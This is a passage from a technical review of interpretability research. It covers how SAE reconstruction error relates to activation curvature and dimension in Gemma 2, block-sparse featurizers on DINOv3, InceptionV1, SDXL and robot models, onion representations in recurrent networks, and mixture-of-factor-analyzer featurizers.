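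### Estimating dimension and curvature

For each layer, Zaher and colleagues calculated four geometric measures from 50,000 activations, and measured the SAEs' errors on different documents. All four measures depend on each activation's nearest neighbours:

- Intrinsic dimension comes from the distances to the two nearest neighbours. If points spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the larger distance divided by the smaller has a median of $2^{1/d}$, so a ratio close to 1 indicates many dimensions.
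- Multi-scale curvature uses PCA on the nearest 30 and the nearest 200 neighbours. The leading components, as many as the layer's estimated dimension, stand in for the tangent plane. The measure is the extra share of variance that they miss in the larger neighbourhood.
- Tangent variation measures how far the tangent plane turns between an activation and its five nearest neighbours.
- Heterogeneity measures how much the local estimates of dimension vary within a neighbourhood.

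Such estimates are fragile in high dimensions. At the six layers with the most SAEs, the estimated dimension was about 15 to 26. If the points are evenly spread, the second-nearest neighbour is typically only 3 to 5 per cent farther away than the nearest at those dimensions, so small disturbances can change the estimate considerably. The curvature measure uses neighbourhoods of 30 and 200 points, which are also very close in size. In 20 dimensions the larger is only about 10 per cent wider, whereas on a curve it would be nearly seven times as wide.

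### Curvature, the exponent and the floor

Each measure alone predicts most of the variation in the exponent between layers, always with a lower exponent where the measure is higher:

| Predictor | Variation explained, Gemma 2 2B | Variation explained, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale curvature | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| Tangent variation | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Intrinsic dimension | 88.0% | 81.2% |
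| Heterogeneity | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| All four | 98.9% | 94.0% |

The relation also transfers between the models. A regression on curvature fitted to the 2B model explained 92.0 per cent of the variation in the 9B model, and one fitted to the 9B model explained 97.0 per cent in the 2B model.

Curvature predicts the exponent fitted without an error floor better than dimension does, which is surprising because, by the tangent argument, dimension should set the rate. Curvature seems to predict this exponent mainly because it predicts how much of the error is floor. Three layers in each model have SAEs of up to seven widths, which allowed Zaher and colleagues to put the floor back into the formula and fit it separately. In the 2B model, these were layers 5, 12 and 19. Without a floor, the exponent fell from 0.23 at the least curved of the three to 0.12 at the most curved. With a floor, it was between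 0.38 and 0.40 at all three. By a rough calculation from these exponents, the floor made up about a third of the smaller SAE's error at the least curved layer and nearly two-thirds at the most curved.

Within each model, the floor was higher at layers with higher curvature and higher dimension. Of the three layers measured in the 9B model, layer 20 had the highest dimension and the highest floor, which fits the constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found there. But three layers per model is very little evidence. The layers rank in the same order by dimension and by curvature, so these aren't separate tests, and the floor would match that order in both models by chance one time in 36.

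The floor could also partly reflect undertraining. Google DeepMind trained the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion, but Zaher and colleagues estimate that the million-latent SAEs needed about 60 billion. If the widest SAEs are more undertrained than the narrower ones, the error curve would flatten at large widths even without a true floor. Zaher and colleagues also dropped 19 of 212 data points that were inconsistent with their formula, mostly from the two largest widths.

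### Experiments that change the geometry

Real layers differ in many ways at once, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. They started each one as a flat region of 4 to 16 dimensions and bent it by a chosen amount with a sum of random waves. On each surface, they trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active per input, and used the same stopping rule for every width.

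The main analysis excludes surfaces with six or fewer dimensions because 32 latents can cover them without a second-order gap. A surface of $d$ dimensions can bend into at most $d(d+1)/2$ further directions, so $d + d(d+1)/2$ latents are enough to span the tangent plane and those directions. A six-dimensional surface therefore needs at most 27 latents. For the 15 to 26 dimensions estimated in Gemma, the formula gives 135 to 377 latents, far more than the 50 active in the main comparison.

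On the 113 remaining curved surfaces, dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how fast the error fell, while the amount of bending explained 9 per cent. Bending explained 51 per cent of the variation in the error that remained at 4,096 latents, and dimension explained 23 per cent. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly.

This agrees well with the tangent argument and is the best evidence that geometry can cause the pattern in Gemma. However, the setting is much simpler than a language model, because each artificial activation is one point on one smooth surface, while a real activation probably adds together many features. Zaher and colleagues also acknowledge that the error at 4,096 latents is only a stand-in for a floor.

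In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) intervened on trained SAEs at one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They collected latent values for text about months, weekdays and chemical elements, clustered these values, and moved whole clusters in steps chosen mainly to reduce the reconstruction error. The clusters moved apart as the error fell, with correlations between separation and error of -0.89 to -0.97. Sun, Wu and colleagues conclude that greater separation causes better reconstruction.

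The experiment doesn't establish that the separation caused the error to fall. The procedure was already minimising the error, so the separation could be a side effect. A follow-up experiment added a term that rewarded separation directly, but the term contributed negligibly to the objective. The procedure also has nothing to keep the shifted latents sparse, so the error may have fallen because more latents were active.

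Their study shows how much an estimate of dimension depends on the data, though it doesn't test the Gemma result because it doesn't measure curvature or compare layers. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, they found about 3 to 4 dimensions within clusters of activations for one concept, after compressing the activations to 50 dimensions. Zaher and colleagues found at least 15 at the same layer with general web text.

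### Whether depth explains the correlation

Neighbouring layers have similar geometry and exponents, so the 68 layers provide much less evidence than 68 independent cases would. A flexible curve fitted to layer number alone explained 99 per cent of the variation in the exponent in both models, slightly more than all four geometric measures did together.

To separate geometry from depth, Zaher and colleagues divided each model's layers into four consecutive blocks and predicted each block from the others, leaving out the layers right next to it. Dimension and curvature together explained 83 per cent of the variation in the 2B model and 96 per cent in the 9B model. A cubic function of depth did worse than guessing the average in the 2B model and explained 18 per cent in the 9B model. They also shifted the exponents along the layers while keeping the geometry fixed, and the true alignment matched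 better than any shifted one.

These results favour geometry, but polynomials extrapolate badly, so they are fairly easy to outperform on unseen blocks. After Zaher and colleagues accounted for depth with the flexible curve, geometry predicted none of the small remaining variation. Depth also predicted nothing that geometry had missed. Any other property with a similar profile across layers could therefore predict reconstruction error as well as curvature does. The transfer between the two models doesn't rule this out, because their profiles are alike.

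### Active features, noise and activation size

The number of features active at once is one such property. If every feature is one-dimensional, as the original linear representation hypothesis requires, activations with the same active features lie on one flat piece. An activation's nearest 30 neighbours might mostly share its features, while the nearest 200 would include activations with other features, which extend in other directions. The curvature measure would then rise even though every piece is flat. More active features would probably also raise the estimated dimension.

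They would make reconstruction harder too, since Zaher and colleagues compare all layers at the same L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found, in a toy model with known features, that an SAE with the correct features reconstructs worse than one that has learned mixtures of them when L0 is below the true number of active features. A layer with more than 50 active features could therefore have an error floor at an L0 of 50 without any curvature. Curvature remained the strongest predictor when Zaher and colleagues varied L0 from 16 to 75, but they did not estimate how many features are active in each layer.

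Noise could also raise the curvature measure. Thirty neighbours span at most 30 directions, so 20 principal components will capture most of their variation whatever the shape, but 200 neighbours can spread over many more directions. For points scattered at random in thousands of dimensions, 20 components would miss about 17 per cent of the local variance with 30 neighbours and 45 per cent with 200. The measure would then be about 0.28, although the data have no curvature. This calculation is not in the paper, which treats noise as high-dimensional with zero curvature.

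Noise also slows the fall in error. Gao and colleagues found an exponent of only 0.04 for SAEs trained on pure Gaussian noise, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations. A noisier layer would therefore tend to have both a high curvature score and a low exponent, which is the correlation seen in Gemma. The tests on artificial surfaces cannot rule this out, because those surfaces contain no noise and their analysis used the known amount of bending instead of the nearest-neighbour estimate.

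Unusually large activations are a less likely cause. They can vary greatly between layers. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 93 to 94 per cent of the variance at two earlier layers but 11 per cent at the last. Yet in the released Gemma Scope SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was typically no more than 5 per cent higher than the total error. Delisle and Tan reported much larger factors for Gemma 2, but those came from SAEs they had trained themselves. Zaher and colleagues also excluded the longest and shortest 5 per cent of activations from their geometric estimates. When they replaced squared error with the angle between each activation and its reconstruction, the share of variation explained changed by at most 3 percentage points.

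A direct test would apply the curvature measure to artificial activations built only from one-dimensional features and noise, with realistic numbers of features active. If these scored as high as Gemma's activations, the correlation would be weak evidence for curved features.

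## Block-sparse featurizers on vision models

An SAE has to spread a circle over several latents, because each latent has only one direction. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replace the single direction with a block, a small group of directions that switch on and off together. They call the result a block-sparse featurizer (BSF), where a featurizer is any method that splits activations into parts meant to be interpretable. On artificial data, single blocks recover known shapes much better than SAE latents do. In vision models, the researchers found one block that covers every orientation of a curve and others that follow the lighting of a scene. But most of the evidence from real models comes from the team that designed the method, which is mostly at Goodfire. Outside researchers have found that features often still split across blocks.

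### Sparse across blocks, free within them

Suppose an activation is the sum of a point on the weekday circle and a point on a temperature curve. Describing it requires stating which features are present and where the activation lies on each, but only the list of features should be short. An SAE's sparsity penalty counts active latents, so it also penalizes the latents that specify position, which is why it favours tiling. If the penalty instead counts blocks, and two directions that span the weekday circle's plane form one block, representing a weekday exactly incurs no larger penalty than approximating it with one direction.

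Fel and colleagues derive such a penalty from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues use, with the extra assumption that each feature lies in a flat subspace of $b$ dimensions. Each feature is present with probability $\pi$. When it is present, its coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of volume $V$, and the activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable coordinates $z$ are then the ones that minimise

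$$\tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2+\lambda\,N(z),\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\Big)$$

where the columns of $D_g$ are the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $N(z)$ is the number of blocks with nonzero coordinates. Switching on a block has a fixed price because every point in the ball is equally probable. The price is higher for rarer features.

This derivation fits subspaces better than manifolds. A circle occupies almost none of the disc around it, so a prior designed for circles would favour points near the rim. A trained block specifies only the plane, so an interpreter still has to find the circle inside it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that assuming flat subspaces is a restriction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count needs about six dimensions, so it would not fit in a block of three.

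The idea is much older than SAEs. In 2006, Yuan and Lin introduced the group lasso, a regression method that penalises the length of each group of coefficients so that whole groups drop out together. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer had applied independent subspace analysis to natural images and learned small groups of filters. The combined energy of each group behaved like a complex cell in the visual cortex, which responds to an edge regardless of its exact location. Their method discarded the position within the subspace for this invariance, whereas a BSF keeps it because it contains the feature's value.

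### Three designs

Fel and colleagues built three BSFs, which differ in how they compute and select the blocks' codes:

- The Vanilla BSF learns a separate linear encoder and decoder. It computes a code $z_g$ for every block, keeps the $k$ codes with the greatest length $\|z_g\|$ and sets the rest to zero.
- The Grassmannian BSF, whose name comes from the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension, uses the decoder's own directions as its encoder, multiplied by one learned scale. The directions within a block are perpendicular and have length 1. It also keeps the $k$ longest codes.
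- The Group Lasso BSF has a separate encoder, whose raw output for block $g$ is $u_g$. It shortens every block by a learned threshold $\theta_g$, and training penalises the total length of the codes. The number of active blocks can therefore vary from one activation to the next.

The shortening rule is

$$z_g=\max\Big(1-\frac{\theta_g}{\|u_g\|},\,0\Big)\,u_g$$

With a threshold of 1, a raw code of $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(2.4, 3.2)$. This weakens the block without changing the direction of its code. Thresholding each coordinate separately would also change the direction, and therefore the value that the code represents.

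The coordinates can be negative, unlike latents in a ReLU SAE. Non-negative coordinates would confine each block to a wedge of its subspace, and a circle centred on the origin would need at least three directions instead of two. With $b=1$, the Vanilla BSF becomes a TopK SAE that allows negative values, which is the baseline in most of the comparisons below.

A single coordinate of a block has no meaning by itself. Rotating the code and applying the matching rotation to the decoder directions changes neither the reconstruction nor the length of the code, so training does not favour any one set of axes. Fel and colleagues therefore use the length of the code as the strength of the feature, like a latent's value in an SAE. To find the feature's value, they apply PCA to the block's contributions and use the leading components as coordinates. In their images, the colour of each patch shows its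 position along the first three components.

### Recovering known shapes

For the synthetic test, Fel and colleagues created 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each activation was the sum of four features, with no added noise. For each feature, they picked the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of its contribution the block reconstructed.

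The three BSFs had an average $R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for the TopK SAE and 0.99 for an oracle given the active subspaces. The SAE's score for each feature used as many of its best-fitting latents as the feature had ambient dimensions, so having smaller units didn't put it at a disadvantage. But the data suit a BSF almost perfectly, because every shape fits in three dimensions, all have the same average size, and the number of active features never varies.

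Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test at Columbia University. They trained the Grassmannian BSF with 256 blocks of three directions, four of them active. They also gave the SAE some help by grouping its latents after training according to their firing statistics. The table gives the average $R^2$ when the features occur independently and when some tend to occur together:

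| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped by PCA on their values | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF still does best, but its lead is smaller than in the original test. Grouping the latents closes about 70 per cent of the gap for independent features and a little over half for correlated ones. The BSF's score is well below 0.93, perhaps because Fel and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method.

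The main cause of failure was features splitting across two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 of these pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to respond to the feature at about the same time. Their subspaces grew more alike for a while, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular, and each block ended up with a different part of the shape. The researchers don't fully understand why this happens. In ten training runs with different seeds, every feature landed in a single block at least once, so all of the shapes can be recovered.

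Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent splitting, and raising the number of active blocks made it worse. With eight active blocks and only four features present, every feature split. This could be a serious problem in real networks, because nobody knows how many features are active in a layer. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a rule called Tournament Top-K. When two blocks with overlapping subspaces compete for the same activation, the rule keeps only the stronger one. If their overlap later becomes large, the rule permanently assigns the feature to the block that has won more often. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77 to 90 per cent.

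All blocks in a BSF have the same size, but features vary in dimension. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw single blocks that covered up to three unrelated linear features. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three directions, but the larger blocks tended to have longer codes, so they were selected most often. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size favored the smallest blocks too strongly. Two other selection rules also failed. The correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss, but features became tied to blocks early in training and gradient descent didn't move them.

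### Counting bits instead of error

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers need another way to compare featurizers. Reconstruction error doesn't work because it falls as the featurizer gets bigger. Fel and colleagues trained 288 BSFs on DINOv3, a Meta vision model that learned from unlabelled images, and reconstruction improved whenever they added blocks, allowed more blocks to be active or made the blocks larger.

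They used description length instead, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

$$L=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L_{\text{code}}+L_{\text{residual}}+\frac{L_{\text{dictionary}}}{N}$$

The first term is the code length for specifying which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The second covers the values of their coordinates, and the third covers the reconstruction error. The last is the code length of the dictionary, shared among $N$ activations. A larger block leaves less error to encode but has more coordinates, so adding dimensions doesn't always reduce the total.

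To choose the reconstruction accuracy, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely to see when simple classifiers trained on them began to fail. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed about 0.9. The main comparison allows an error of 20 per cent, in line with the lower limit.

Blocks are much cheaper to name than separate latents. Take 1,000 blocks of three directions, ten of them active. Naming the ten takes

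$$\log_2\binom{1000}{10}\approx 78\ \text{bits}$$

An SAE with the same 3,000 directions and 30 active latents needs

$$\log_2\binom{3000}{30}\approx 239\ \text{bits}$$

Both then transmit 30 coordinates. The SAE needs 161 more bits because it can select any 30 directions. The formula assumes that every set of latents is equally likely. If latents that share a circle tend to fire together, a code that exploited this would need fewer bits, so 239 is an upper estimate of what a good code for the SAE would need.

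On DINOv3, the Grassmannian BSF gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, and the best block size fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. The Vanilla BSF did best with one to three directions per block, so in some settings single directions did as well as any larger block. Fel and colleagues note that the minima in description length are shallow, and they trust the general trend more than any exact block size.

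The published curves also don't test the saving in the example above. Each curve fixes the number of blocks and how many are active, and varies only the block size. Going from one direction per block to three therefore triples the size of the dictionary and the number of active coordinates, while the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks stays the same. The curves show that the extra coordinates save more bits in the residual than they take to encode. A comparison with equal resources would set, for instance, 8,192 blocks of four directions with 16 active against 32,768 latents with 64 active. Identifying the active units would take about 164 bits for the blocks and 664 for the latents. Blocks might well need fewer bits in total, since the SAE would have to save 500 bits elsewhere to match them, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

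### How many dimensions a visual concept uses

A block doesn't have to use all its dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured how many it does use with the stable rank, which is roughly the total variance of a block's code divided by the variance along its strongest direction. It equals 1 if the code varies along a single line, and $b$ if it varies equally in every direction. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a plain-language account of the work by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes this as unsurprising, since images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

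The number of dimensions depends heavily on the measure. The appendix of the original paper also reports the effective rank, which accounts for the whole spread of variance instead of comparing it with the strongest direction. For Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks with 16 directions, the effective rank was about 60 to 66 per cent of the maximum, or around ten dimensions. This is compatible with the lower stable rank. If one direction holds a third of the variance and the other 15 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is about 11.5. So a typical block has a few strong directions, but the others aren't necessarily empty.

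A stable rank of 3 also doesn't show that a block contains one three-dimensional feature, because three unrelated linear features sharing the block would give the same value. Jerpelea and Ananthram observed this kind of sharing in their artificial data. By Engels and colleagues' definition, such a block would be a mixture and therefore reducible. The estimate of two to four dimensions is a reasonable guide for choosing a block size, but weaker evidence about how many dimensions the concepts have.

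### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is a useful test because researchers already knew something about its geometry. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a family of neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, with gaps between the orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAE latents include more curve detectors, which are also spread across orientations and fill some of these gaps.

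Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 directions per block and found a single block that stayed active at every orientation. They then showed the network artificial curves turned through 360 degrees, recorded the block's contribution at each angle, and split the resulting closed loop into Fourier modes. The first mode repeats once per full turn, the second repeats every 180 degrees, and the third every 120. The table gives the share of variance in each mode:

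| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Control: mode 1 plus random noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Any closed loop can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so noise alone would be expected to produce some variance in the higher modes. To test whether noise explained the results, the researchers passed an artificial signal through the same block. The signal contained only the first mode and as much noise as there was variance outside that mode in the real data. The second and third modes were more than 300 times as strong in the real data as in this control, so noise alone does not explain them.

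Earlier work found that some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest that this happens because these neurons read from the second mode.

However, the higher modes may not be separate features, since they would also appear if the network bent its loop to keep neighbouring orientations apart, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its character count. The similarity between two orientations falls to half its maximum at a difference of about 34 degrees with the shares in the table, compared with 60 degrees on a plain circle. The network's response has even more variance in the higher modes than the block does, so the block slightly smooths the loop.

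This curve also shows how the stable rank can understate the number of dimensions needed. If each mode's variance is split evenly between its two directions, the strongest direction has about 29 per cent of the total variance and the stable rank is 3.4. But the first three modes alone span six dimensions, so a block of three directions could not have represented the curve.

### Classes, lighting and shadows in DINOv3

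To see whether blocks correspond to recognisable concepts, Fel and colleagues looked for the single block or SAE latent that best detected each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Blocks had higher F1 scores than latents at every level of sparsity, and larger blocks did better. This is partly because the researchers used the class labels to fit the most useful direction within each block's subspace, which they couldn't do for a latent because it has only one direction.

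Maps of where blocks fire were also smoother than maps of where single latents fire. With 64 blocks or 64 latents active, the maps for blocks of four directions varied about a fifth as much between neighbouring patches. One would expect this if a block stays active across a whole object while the active latents change from patch to patch. But here too, the blocks had four times as many active coordinates.

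For the lighting test, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around them and changing its height. They ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all twelve. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active on every model, so they don't depend on the object in the scene. The first block's strength, plotted against the sun's direction, followed the true luminance at each height of the sun.

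This result is appealing because the renderer provides the correct luminance, but it is little evidence that blocks are necessary. The length of the block's code matched the luminance, and that length is a single number, like the activation of an SAE latent. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to break the lighting into many latents, but they don't report running the same search on an SAE.

Outside results on DINOv3 are less favourable. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and found blocks for the colour, position and orientation of artificial shapes. Removing blocks changed the linked features, but most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect.

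Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, measured how much of an object a single block captures. For each object in a photograph, they took the difference between its average activation and that of the surrounding patches, then calculated how much of this difference the best block could reconstruct. The best Vanilla block captured about 21 per cent. The figure was almost the same for 1,024 blocks of three directions and 4,096 blocks of twelve, so the low score is not mainly due to small blocks. A low score doesn't necessarily mean failure, since an object can involve several concepts. In Fel and colleagues' example, a rabbit's ears and face have separate blocks.

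Chang and Krutsylo then used outlines of labelled objects to set the starting directions and added training terms that reward a block for representing one object. With 4,096 blocks, the share captured doubled to 43 per cent, while the variance explained fell from 80.4 to 76.9 per cent. A block can therefore represent more of an object than it does when trained only for reconstruction. They also used language models to judge whether the image patches that activate a block most strongly share a specific meaning. The language models judged that they did in 60 per cent of pairs for Vanilla blocks and 93 per cent for guided ones. The featurizers in this test had only 75 blocks, so each block probably covered several concepts, and the comparison didn't include an ordinary SAE.

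### Steering with a block

If a block contains the range of values a concept can take, moving between points in the block should change the concept without destroying it. Fel and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen point during four steps of image generation. Different points produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

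They also fitted a flexible grid, called a Kohonen map, to the points that a block takes on real images, and generated one image for each grid point. Across the grid for hats, the brim, crown and orientation changed gradually, but neither axis had a clear meaning.

The evidence consists of selected images. The paper gives no score for image quality or for control over the result, and doesn't compare the edits with SAE steering. It argues that the images remain natural because the edits stay in the part of the block that real activations occupy. That agrees with what Wurgaft and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody has measured it for these blocks in SDXL.

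*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) provides numbers and a baseline. It compares Vanilla BSFs with SAEs in models that turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements. Both kinds of featurizer learned from the same 52 million activations. In the first test, the researchers told a model called MolmoAct2 to pick up one of two objects, and edited a few blocks or latents to make it reach for the other. They scored each edit as a percentage of the effect of replacing the full activations:

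| Tokens edited | Blocks used | Effect | SAE latents used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name (layer 3) | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Camera image (layer 7) | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action readout (layer 23) | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks need fewer edits in two of the three cases, but each block has three coordinates, so editing 20 blocks changes about 60 numbers. At layer 23, a single latent does almost as well as a block, which suggests that one direction is enough for that choice. On the camera image, the SAE is clearly better.

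The second test used complete tasks, in which the robot had to pick up an object and put it in a basket. When the object's name was edited using blocks, the robot completed the task with the substituted object in 56 of 60 trials, compared with 45 of 60 when it was edited using latents. This is the best evidence so far that blocks help with steering. However, it covers only three pairs of objects, and the block edits again changed about seven numbers, while the latent edits changed two or three.

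### Beyond images

Fel and colleagues suspect that using blocks directly on language or video would be a mismatch, because concepts there may be hierarchical, overlap or unfold over time. Fel, Kowal and Byun say that robot models, for example, will probably need their own variant because their activations follow a path through time.

Ordinary blocks worked better in robot models than this suggests. The models include a language component, and some blocks respond to both pictures and words. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes a block for containers in the model π0.5 that is active on both camera images and the instruction. Different container words occupy different regions of the block. In MolmoAct2, blocks of 16 directions had an average stable rank of about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3.

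These examples are very different from the weekday circle or the character count, because the instructions are short and concern a few objects, and the robot study mostly measures movement. A direct test on language would be to train the three BSFs on Llama 3.1 8B and check whether a single block represents the ages, years or colours that Bhalla and colleagues found spread over many latents.

Online reaction has been limited. In a forum discussion of *Structuring Sparsity*, one reader hoped for a version for language models. Another objected that the method is still "lossy" because it infers concepts by fitting a dictionary to activations, and wanted a method that reads the exact manifold from the network's weights. The objection applies equally to SAEs, and using blocks does not resolve it. Blocks are still trained only to reconstruct activations, whether or not the network uses the resulting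 subspace as a unit.

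## Designs that replace the sparse linear sum

Block-sparse featurizers enlarge an SAE's unit from a direction to a subspace, but they still rebuild each activation by adding up a few parts. Other designs also change how the parts are found or combined. MFA assigns each activation to a region, SpaDE measures the activation's distance from a set of prototypes, SMixAE finds its blocks with a nonlinear encoder, and bilinear autoencoders reconstruct products of the activation's entries instead of the entries themselves. Of these, MFA has the strongest results in language models for steering and for locating single concepts, but it handles several simultaneous features poorly. None of the four is built for the most extreme known case, where small recurrent networks store information that no subspace can isolate.

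### Positions stored by magnitude

Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in one vector, the hidden state. The hidden states had between 48 and 1,024 entries, and even the smallest networks repeated 95 per cent of the sequences without a mistake.

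The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each of the resulting coordinates to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the new tokens in those positions and the old ones elsewhere. They did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. For a third kind of edit, they learned one vector for each token and a scale for each position, then subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's at that scale. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced exactly the intended sequence:

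| Entries in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| One vector per token, scaled by position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the scaled edit works. The subspace method itself isn't at fault, because it succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their own output as input. The scaled edit also works in the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position, so its success alone does not show that a network stores positions by magnitude. The evidence that the two smallest networks do so is that the scaled edit works and both subspace edits fail.

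Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations". The first token has the largest scale, so it dominates the hidden state and the network outputs it. The network then receives that token as input and removes its contribution, which leaves the second token with the largest scale. A hidden state with 64 entries could not easily hold a separate direction for every combination of token and position. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, which the network reuses at different scales.

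Suppose, for example, that the tokens have perpendicular directions and each position has a tenth of the scale of the one before. The sequence "a, b, c" becomes $a + 0.1\,b + 0.01\,c$. An SAE with one latent per token could represent this, but the latents' strengths would encode the order, and "a, b, a" would give the latent for "a" a value of 1.01. The third token in "a, b, c" also accounts for only about 0.01 per cent of the squared length, so an SAE could drop it, and everything after it, with almost no effect on reconstruction error.

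These are toy networks doing a toy task, and the larger ones used ordinary subspaces when they had room for them. An onion also suits only information that the network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, could learn something similar because they have to fit many features into comparatively small activations. Normalisation would not rule this out, since rescaling a whole activation keeps the ratios between the onion's layers. But attention gives a transformer access to earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector.

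### Choosing one part or adding several

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues take a different approach to structure that single directions miss. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions and describe the variation inside each one. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. To generate an activation, the model picks one component $k$ and then a point near its centre:

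$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the component's centroid, the columns of $W_k$ span a small subspace around it, $z$ gives the position in that subspace, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Given a real activation, the model calculates each component's responsibility, the probability that the component produced that activation. The responsibilities add up to 1, and the reconstruction is the average of the components' reconstructions, weighted by responsibility.

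Despite its name, a mixture model generates each activation from a single component. If two components each have a responsibility of 0.5, each has a 50% probability under the model of having produced the activation. It does not mean that both are present.

This matters when an activation contains two features. Suppose one feature contributes a point $a$ in one plane and the other a point $b$ in a perpendicular plane. The sum $a + b$ lies in neither plane. If each component covers one plane, the first can reconstruct $a$ and the second $b$, but a weighted average of the two is always shorter than $a + b$. Equal weights give half of $a + b$, which leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained. With four perpendicular features of equal size, equal weights explain 44 per cent of the squared length, and putting all the weight on one component explains 25 per cent.

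Fel and colleagues tested their block-sparse featurizers on synthetic data in which every activation is a sum of four features. On this test, MFA did about as badly as the rough calculation suggests. Its best component for each feature had an average $R^2$ of 0.38, and its overall reconstruction levelled off near 0.47. An ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.53, and the block-sparse featurizers scored 0.93 to 0.97.

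A mixture can represent a sum exactly if it has a component for that combination of features. But the test has 128 features, so covering every combination of four this way would take about 10.7 million components. The landmark dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues analysed have the same problem.

Fel and colleagues then kept MFA's learned subspaces and changed only how they were used. For each activation, they chose the few best-fitting subspaces and found the coordinates in all of them together, so that the contributions could add up. In some versions, they also trained the result a little further. The score rose to 0.88, so MFA had learned useful subspaces, and most of its failure came from averaging them. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because it abandons the assumption that one component produced each activation. They suggest developing a proper statistical model with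 several active components.

### MFA in language models

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations for each MFA. The MFAs had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, each with ten directions of variation.

Some components were narrow and covered a single word, such as "National", with directions that reflected the word's context. Others were broad and covered a topic, such as films, with directions that separated genres. The share of narrow components in Gemma grew considerably as the number of components increased, but most components in Llama stayed broad even with 32,000. When interpreting components, a reader learns much less from one that covers a single word than from one that covers a topic.

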